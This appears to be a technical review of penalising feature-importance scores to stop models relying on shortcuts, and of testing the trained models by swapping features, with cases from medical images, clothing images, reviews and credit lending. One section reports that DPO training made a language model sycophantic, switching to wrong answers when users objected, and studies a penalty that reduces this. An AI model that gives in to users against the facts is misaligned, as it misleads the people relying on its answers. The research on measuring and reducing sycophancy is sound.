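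Goodfire's researchers then tried to find the shortcut automatically. They gave a language model the image regions where 120 sparse-autoencoder features were most active and used it to flag features that marked something other than the disease. The flagged features marked electrode leads, printed text and image borders as well as drains. Penalising eight directions derived from these features matched or exceeded the 56.0% in several cases.

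This result still depends on drain labels. The images used to compute the directions came from a set balanced by drain status, and the researchers chose the settings by validation accuracy across the four combinations of drain and disease. The test was also small, with 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. An accuracy of 56% is barely better than guessing between two diagnoses, even if it matches balanced training.

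### Sycophancy in language models

A sycophantic model gives in to the user when it should not. Goodfire's researchers measured this by asking multiple-choice questions, objecting to the model's answers and counting how often it changed them. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. DPO makes the language model OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples.

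The likely cause is that a large model wrote the preferred replies and a much smaller, far less sycophantic one wrote the rejected ones. Training on the contrast may pass on the large model's sycophancy even if no single reply shows it. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the direction came from 4,706 conversations in which the model first answered correctly. It then switched to a wrong answer in 2,217 of them and did not in the other 2,489. The penalty acted after layer 17 of 32 and limited how much the model's preference for one reply over the other depended on this direction. The program recomputed the direction every 10 steps. With gradient times input, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, though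 the evidence from the largest is less precise because DPO had raised its sycophancy less.

The shuffle and noise penalties did not work. They would be equivalent to gradient times input if the readout were linear, but this equivalence evidently does not hold for a readout made of 15 transformer layers. The study's conjecture is that the failed methods need some visible sign of sycophancy in the training data.

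To find where the penalty had acted, the researchers copied groups of five layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying layers at or just below the penalty transferred up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, with average benchmark accuracy within 0.6 points. Copying single layers from above the penalty transferred none. The penalty therefore seems to have changed mainly what the lower layers passed on, rather than how the upper layers used it. A new linear classifier could still detect sycophancy perfectly in the activations, so the penalty did not erase the concept.

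The sycophancy measure counts actual answers, but a model that has become stubborn would also change its answers less often. A fuller test would include correct objections, which a good model should accept.

### Penalising and matching scores for words

Other researchers penalise the importance of individual words. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) trained the language model RoBERTa to recognise positive and negative reviews. Their method penalises the importance scores of the highest-scoring quarter of tokens (words or parts of words) in each text, so nobody has to identify a shortcut in advance. But it cannot distinguish a misleading hashtag from a word like "terrible", which should have a high score.

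The score is gradient times input in the last layer, computed with the gradient of the loss instead of a logit. With two classes, the loss gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the correct class. For the same reliance on a word, the squared penalty is therefore 2,500 times smaller when that probability is 0.99 than when it is 0.5. A model can avoid most of the penalty by becoming confident, even if its confidence comes from a shortcut.

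The choice of layer may also cause a problem. Harkare and colleagues describe the text's overall representation as the final state of a special summary token. If the classifier uses only that state, every ordinary word scores exactly zero in the last layer, because its influence has already passed to the summary token.

Harkare and colleagues trained on three kinds of reviews and tested on tweets. The gap in F1 score between reviews and tweets was 0.244 with the full method, 0.260 without the score penalty and 0.261 with randomly chosen tokens. Over eight training runs, the full method's advantages over these two variants are only about 1.4 and 1.9 standard errors, so the benefit is uncertain. They also tested whether shifts in integrated gradients between two kinds of text predict how badly a model transfers from one to the other, and found no meaningful correlation.

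*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains small language models to match a target score for each word. The targets combine LIME scores, integrated gradients from a related model, and scores that measure how hiding words changes a large language model's confidence in the correct label. The large model is given the full list of labels, which helps it separate similar ones. For example, in a request to check an alarm, "alarm" fits the labels for both checking and setting an alarm, so "check" is the word that distinguishes them.

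The paper reports better accuracy and robustness on three datasets. However, the training objective rewards agreement with other models' scores, even when those scores reflect shortcuts. It also requires a target score for every word, and as Ross and colleagues objected, nobody knows in advance how high the scores should be.

Madsen and colleagues build the scores into the model instead of penalising them. In Steerling-8B, a layer just before the output represents the text partly through named concepts, chosen from a library of more than 33,000. Each concept adds a fixed, known amount to every output logit, so its score is exact for the same reason as in a linear readout. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A developer can suppress a concept such as gender by removing its contribution.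 But gender can still influence the output through related concepts or through a channel in the same layer that carries information the named concepts do not cover.

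## Checking the trained model by its behaviour

When a model has been trained to lower an importance score, a low score is weak evidence about the model. Measurements that training did not optimise are better evidence, and most of them record what the model does when its inputs change.

### The order of the checks

The most direct check is to change only the constrained feature and measure the output. A lender can switch each applicant's gender code in a credit table. A developer can paste the shortcut into a photograph, as *Stable but Wrong* (2026) does for a CIFAR-10 network that had learned to use a patch. Adding the patch to 9,000 test images changed the predicted class for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the shortcut. The 1.2% is a more realistic target than zero, because pasting anything into a picture changes a few predictions. Further training on counterexamples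 lowered the 33.5% to about 10.1%. But training on similar images without the patch also lowered it by about 9 points, so more than a third of the improvement did not depend on the counterexamples.

A swap test should also record the size of the change in output. A swap that lowers an applicant's approval score from 0.9 to 0.6 may not change the decision, but the drop of 0.3 exceeds a limit of 0.1.

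The next check measures accuracy on data where the shortcut is random. Ordinary test data usually contain the shortcut, so a model can score well by using it. More elaborate measurements on ordinary data do not solve this problem. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained models to answer questions about images and tried to predict each model's accuracy on shifted data. Plain accuracy on ordinary data correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data. The correlation was only 0.33 for accuracy on images reduced to their important regions, and 0.16 for the consistency of answers when unimportant regions changed. Combining such measurements with plain accuracy did not improve the prediction.

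Reduced images are more useful for showing which evidence a model uses. The developer tests the model once on images with only the shortcut and once on images with only the object. Dembinsky and colleagues subtract the first accuracy from the second, but both accuracies matter. If accuracy falls from 80% to 30% on shortcut-only images and from 60% to 30% on object-only images, the difference rises from −20 to 0 points, even though the model has become much worse at its task.

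Average accuracy can hide failures in the few cases where the shortcut misleads, so the developer should also compute worst-group accuracy, where each group is a combination of class and shortcut version. This requires enough examples in every group. Suppose a task has ten classes and ten versions of a shortcut, and the version matches the class in 95% of 5,000 test images. The 250 mismatched images are spread over 90 groups, so each has fewer than three on average. If the shortcut version is random instead, each group has about 50 images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that small groups in the validation data make the choice of training settings unreliable.

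After these tests, the developer can compute the model's feature-importance scores with a method from a different family than the one used in training. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) did this on Decoy MNIST in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. The last three columns give the average strength of each method's scores on the misleading square, in per cent.

| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
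|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Input gradient penalty | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Each penalty reduced the score it targeted to nearly zero and lowered the others much less. The gradient penalty restored accuracy to 98.8%, the same as networks trained on digits without squares, even though the LIME scores on the square remained high. The network trained on counterexamples, with no penalty on any score, had the highest LIME score of the three corrected networks. A remaining LIME score of 30 or 35 therefore does not prove that a network relies on the square. The developer should compare it with the score of a model known not to use the shortcut.

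These checks need repeating over several random seeds. If a method had no effect, each run would be equally likely to improve or get worse, and the probability that five runs would all improve is 1 in 32. Five runs are therefore close to the minimum for telling a small effect from chance.

### Score penalties and data changes on the same images

Dembinsky and colleagues built their images by placing Fashion-MNIST clothing items on CIFAR-10 photographs at random sizes, angles and positions. The network had to name the item. As a shortcut, they added a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set of 5,000 images kept this correlation, and in another the shortcut was random. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned the transformer ViT-B/16,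 using the outline of the clothing as the mask.

The comparison covered four additions to the training loss, all from *VisFIS*. Two change the training images and two act on the input gradient.

| Name | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Images with only the clothing on a plain background, with the correct label |
| Uncertainty | Images with the clothing covered, where the network should give every class the same probability |
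| Invariance | A penalty on the share of the gradient outside the clothing |
| Alignment | A penalty on the difference between the gradient map and the mask |

Sufficiency improved behaviour the most, with the accuracy gain of up to 4.8 percentage points mentioned in the first section, compared with at most 1.6 for the two gradient penalties. Most of the gains came where the shortcut was strong. Without a shortcut, none of the methods helped noticeably, and Uncertainty rarely helped at all. The benefits did not add up when all four methods were combined, and the combination often lowered accuracy on the test set with the original correlation. Some loss there is expected, because using the shortcut improves accuracy on that test set.

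Sufficiency helped less when the shortcut was a tint, and the gradient penalties came closer to matching it. Keeping only the clothing in an image removes a square in the corner and most of the background, but a tint also covers the clothing, so a network trained on the cut-out images can still learn the tint.

On shortcut-only and object-only images, Sufficiency again gave the most reliable shift towards the clothing. This is partly because the object-only test images have the same form as the extra training images, which show clothing on a plain background. Accuracy with a random shortcut is a fairer comparison, since none of the methods trained on such images.

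The gradient penalties did best on plausibility, raising the share of importance inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average. For the plain gradient, this share is 1 minus the Invariance penalty, so an increase mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty. The improvement carried over to two related scores, integrated gradients and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which run the model on altered images. This pattern is consistent with the small gains in accuracy.

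Neither approach reliably raised the Decaying Degradation Score, a measure of faithfulness that tests whether removing the highest-scoring pixels quickly changes the prediction. With a strong background shortcut, Sufficiency improved the ResNet18's accuracy and its preference for the clothing, but the Decaying Degradation Score fell for all six scoring methods.

Such a fall can occur even when the scores are as faithful as before, because the measure also depends on how many pixels the model uses. Suppose one model relies on a square that covers 5% of the image, and another relies on an object that covers 30% and changes its prediction once half the object is gone. Both models' scores rank their pixels perfectly. With twenty removal steps, the first model gets 5.51 and the second gets 3.64, because the second model's prediction does not change until the third step. A model that moves from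 relying on a small patch to relying on a whole garment can lose points for the same reason.

### How far these results reach

The main figures show results for the penalty strength with the best accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts, although the appendix describes tuning on the validation set. Choosing the best of several settings on the test set makes gains look larger. If five settings were equally good and their results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would appear about 1.2 points better than the average, which is not much less than a gain of 1.6 points. But every method benefits from this selection, so it cannot explain why the gradient penalties did worse than Sufficiency.

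The penalties may also have been too weak. Their strengths ranged from 0.05 to 1, and the Invariance penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss, especially for the transformer. In those cases it made up only about 1% of the total even at the highest strength. Dembinsky and colleagues observed that the gradient maps changed at small strengths and then stopped improving, which suggests that a stronger penalty would not have improved them much further. It is unclear whether a stronger penalty would have changed the model's behaviour.

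They optimised only the plain gradient, so the results provide no direct evidence about LRP penalties, which did much better than gradient penalties in experiments by Bassi and colleagues. The images are also artificial, with exact masks and a single known shortcut, whereas real shortcuts are usually less clearly defined.

### X-rays from two hospitals

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested similar methods on real X-rays. For the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, they combined images from two sources. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in the test data 90% came from the other. A circular mask marked the edges of the image as irrelevant. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient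 from the front or the back. For this task, doctors had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

The table gives averages over ten seeds. "Overlap" compares the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest with the relevant region, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows ROC-AUC when the training and test data contained no shortcut.

| Training | Heart: ROC-AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: ROC-AUC | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia, no shortcut: ROC-AUC |
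|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Activation matching (ActDiff) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Gradient penalty, logit difference | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty, sum of log probabilities | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations for an image and for a copy whose irrelevant pixels have been shuffled. On pneumonia, it raised ROC-AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between the score map and the doctors' boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. A developer who chose the model with the highest overlap would therefore have rejected the one with the best ROC-AUC. The overlap also fell when the scores were computed by occlusion, so the result does not depend on gradients.

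The two gradient penalties differ mainly in which output's gradient they penalise. Penalising the gradient of the logit difference worked much better than penalising the gradient of the sum of log probabilities, which vanishes where the model is undecided. Tuning may explain part of this gap, since the search for settings used a single seed.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that good score maps and good performance on shifted data are only weakly related in real images. They found a strong relation on artificial images of crosses with a box as the shortcut, likely because the box had a fixed position outside the mask. In lung images, differences between hospitals or directions of view can affect the contrast and shape of the lungs themselves, and a mask that marks the lungs as relevant leaves those clues available to the model. The study measured overlap with human annotations, which is plausibility,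 but did not test whether the scores were faithful.

The last column shows that changing the data can hurt performance when there is no shortcut to remove. Shuffling the irrelevant pixels lowered ROC-AUC on pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while the gradient penalties lowered it by only 0.01.

### Experiments where score penalties helped

In the *VisFIS* experiments, a penalty on importance scores worked at least as well as changing the data. The main test used computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and the shifted data had different proportions of question types. Ordinary training reached 36.8% accuracy on the shifted data. Aligning the input gradient with the masks added 4.8 percentage points, and training on images reduced to the important regions added 4.1. All four additions together raised accuracy to 43.8%.

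Of the 4.1 points, 2.3 came from training on randomly chosen regions rather than from the masks, probably because this made the models less dependent on any single region. The full method still seems to use the information in the masks, because accuracy fell to 33.3% when Ying and colleagues replaced them with random ones. This control matters because an earlier study of such methods had found equal gains from random masks. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar failure in a method called CDEP, which improved accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 points with correct ones.

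Ying and colleagues also examined four million individual predictions. Among those with faithful scores, about 90% were right when the scores closely matched the human mask, compared with about 12.5% when they matched it poorly. The match had almost no relation to accuracy when the scores were unfaithful. These are correlations, so they do not prove that making faithful scores more plausible corrects a model.

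In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) took their targets from physics instead of human annotation. Their networks locate the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moves. A standard formula gives the stress around the tip, and the training loss rewarded score maps that resembled this stress field. They first tested seven scoring methods on an existing network, partly for faithfulness, and chose Grad-CAM++. They then trained ten networks for each of five targets, two of which they deliberately placed in the corners of the image.

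In the table, a lower removal measure means that the prediction worsens faster when high-scoring regions are removed. Reliability is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected region. The reliability figures come from a specimen with a different size and load.

| Target for the scores | Validation loss | Removal measure: before | After | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
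| Stress field, on or off | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The on-or-off and graded targets tied for the lowest validation loss, and the on-or-off target gave the highest reliability. The graded target came from the same physics and produced the most faithful scores, but its reliability was the lowest and varied by 28 points between runs. Sound targets and faithful scores were therefore not enough to ensure high reliability. Reliability is also a lenient measure, because a network that marks one region in the wrong place still passes.

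The misleading targets serve as a control. Networks trained to show high importance in a corner still found cracks about as well as ordinary networks on the validation data. Training had moved their score maps towards a region that should not matter without making their predictions much worse. A map that highlights the right region after such training is therefore not good evidence that the network relies on that region. The removal measure did detect the problem, since it got worse for both misleading targets.

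### Why the results differ

The type of shortcut explains much of the disagreement. A mask can separate a coloured square from an item of clothing, which gives both score penalties and data changes a clear target, but it cannot separate a tint or a hospital's typical contrast from the object. In *VisFIS*, the shift was in the questions rather than in an image shortcut, so a penalty that made the models use the relevant parts of the image could help without removing a shortcut.

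Masks also vary in quality. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features given to question-answering models often lack the annotated objects. They found that visual grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this. Talies and colleagues used a physics formula to compute a target for every image instead of drawing masks by hand, but they admit that few tasks have such a formula.

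Starting with a faithful score probably helps too, though the evidence is weaker. Talies and colleagues checked their score before training but did not train with an unfaithful one for comparison. Ying and colleagues compared several scores as training targets and were surprised to find that the plain gradient worked better than integrated gradients and methods that remove regions. A score's faithfulness in the original model may matter less than how easily training can change the score without changing how much the model relies on the feature, which no test on the original model can measure.

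### Changing the training data instead

Changing the data is easy for a single column. The lender copies every record, switches the gender code in the copy and keeps the label. Gender then adds no information about repayment beyond the other columns, so using it does not reduce the task loss. Images require more work, and the best method depends on what the developer has.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
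|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature and keep the label | A realistic way to switch it | Related features still carry the information |
| Remove the background | Masks and a shortcut outside the object | Tints and similar shortcuts survive |
| Balance the groups | Group labels and enough examples of each group | The smallest group limits the amount of data |
| Generate counterexamples | An image generator and someone to check its images | Expensive with many classes |
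| Penalise a score | A differentiable score, with masks or a concept direction | The score can fall while reliance stays the same |

Delzer and Bender compared several of these on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts. The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender helped to develop. A generator changes an image slightly until the classifier changes its decision, and an expert or an unbiased model then checks the result. If the true class has not changed, the classifier has reacted to something irrelevant, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This can work even if every training image contains the shortcut, which makes balancing the groups impossible. A penalty on a concept direction requires at least one class with examples both with and without the shortcut.

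Score penalties have advantages when annotations are few or incomplete. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed many more. With masks that covered only part of the square, the penalty still raised accuracy by 19.6 points, almost as much as with complete masks. Counterexamples raised it by 6.7 points, rather than the 20 points gained with complete masks, because the rest of the square stayed in the new images. The R4 penalty of Ghitu and colleagues also works with masks on only 20% of the training images.

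Importance scores can also guide changes to the training data rather than serve as a training target. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the image regions whose removal pushes a model towards a wrong class, fills them in, and trains the model on the altered images with their original labels. This raised the accuracy of a CLIP model by 5.7 points on ImageNet and 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions. The method teaches the model to use more of the object but does not limit its reliance on any particular feature, so a swap test would still be necessary.

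If retraining is too expensive, the developer may be able to edit the weights instead. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start with an image that contains the shortcut and a cleaned copy. They use integrated gradients between the two to find the layer most responsible for the shortcut's effect, then change that layer so that it responds to both images in the same way. They report good results with as few as one cleaned image.

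### A model that meets its limit but fails the swap test

Suppose a lender allows gender to change an applicant's estimated chance of repayment by at most 0.1. It trains a network with a penalty on the input gradient. On 1,000 new applicants the highest gradient is 0.04, so every applicant meets the limit by this measure. The lender then switches each applicant's gender code. The output changes by 0.30 for 200 applicants and by 0.02 for the other 800. One applicant in five is therefore far over the limit, even though the average change of 0.076 is below it.

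Before rejecting the model, the lender should check that the switched records are realistic. If the table has a column for maternity leave, switching the code can create men on maternity leave, and the model's output for them means little. If this applies to 12 of the 200, the model still fails, because the other 188 are ordinary combinations that also occur in the data.

The lender next calculates the output at several values between the two codes and finds that it is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Raising the penalty strength would not help, because the gradients at the recorded codes are already low. The lender could delete the column or add switched copies of the records, but both aim for no direct influence at all, and the lender has decided to allow some. It therefore replaces the gradient penalty with a penalty on the effect it wants to limit:

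$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\; |f(x, 1) - f(x, 0)| - 0.1\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the applicant's other features.

The lender retrains with five seeds, and the five models' largest changes among the 1,000 applicants are 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.13. It rejects the last model and picks the most accurate of the others. Because it used these applicants to choose a model, it repeats the swap test on 1,000 new ones and finds no breach. If the model broke the limit for more than 0.3% of all applicants, a sample of this size would have about a 95% chance of showing at least one breach.

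The model now meets the limit on the gender column. The lender still compares approval rates and finds that they are 62% for men and 54% for women. Switching the gender code changes almost none of these decisions, so most of the gap must come from the other columns. Some of them may reflect real differences in income or debt, and others may stand in for gender. The lender has to examine those columns separately, because a stricter limit on the gender column would hardly change the gap.
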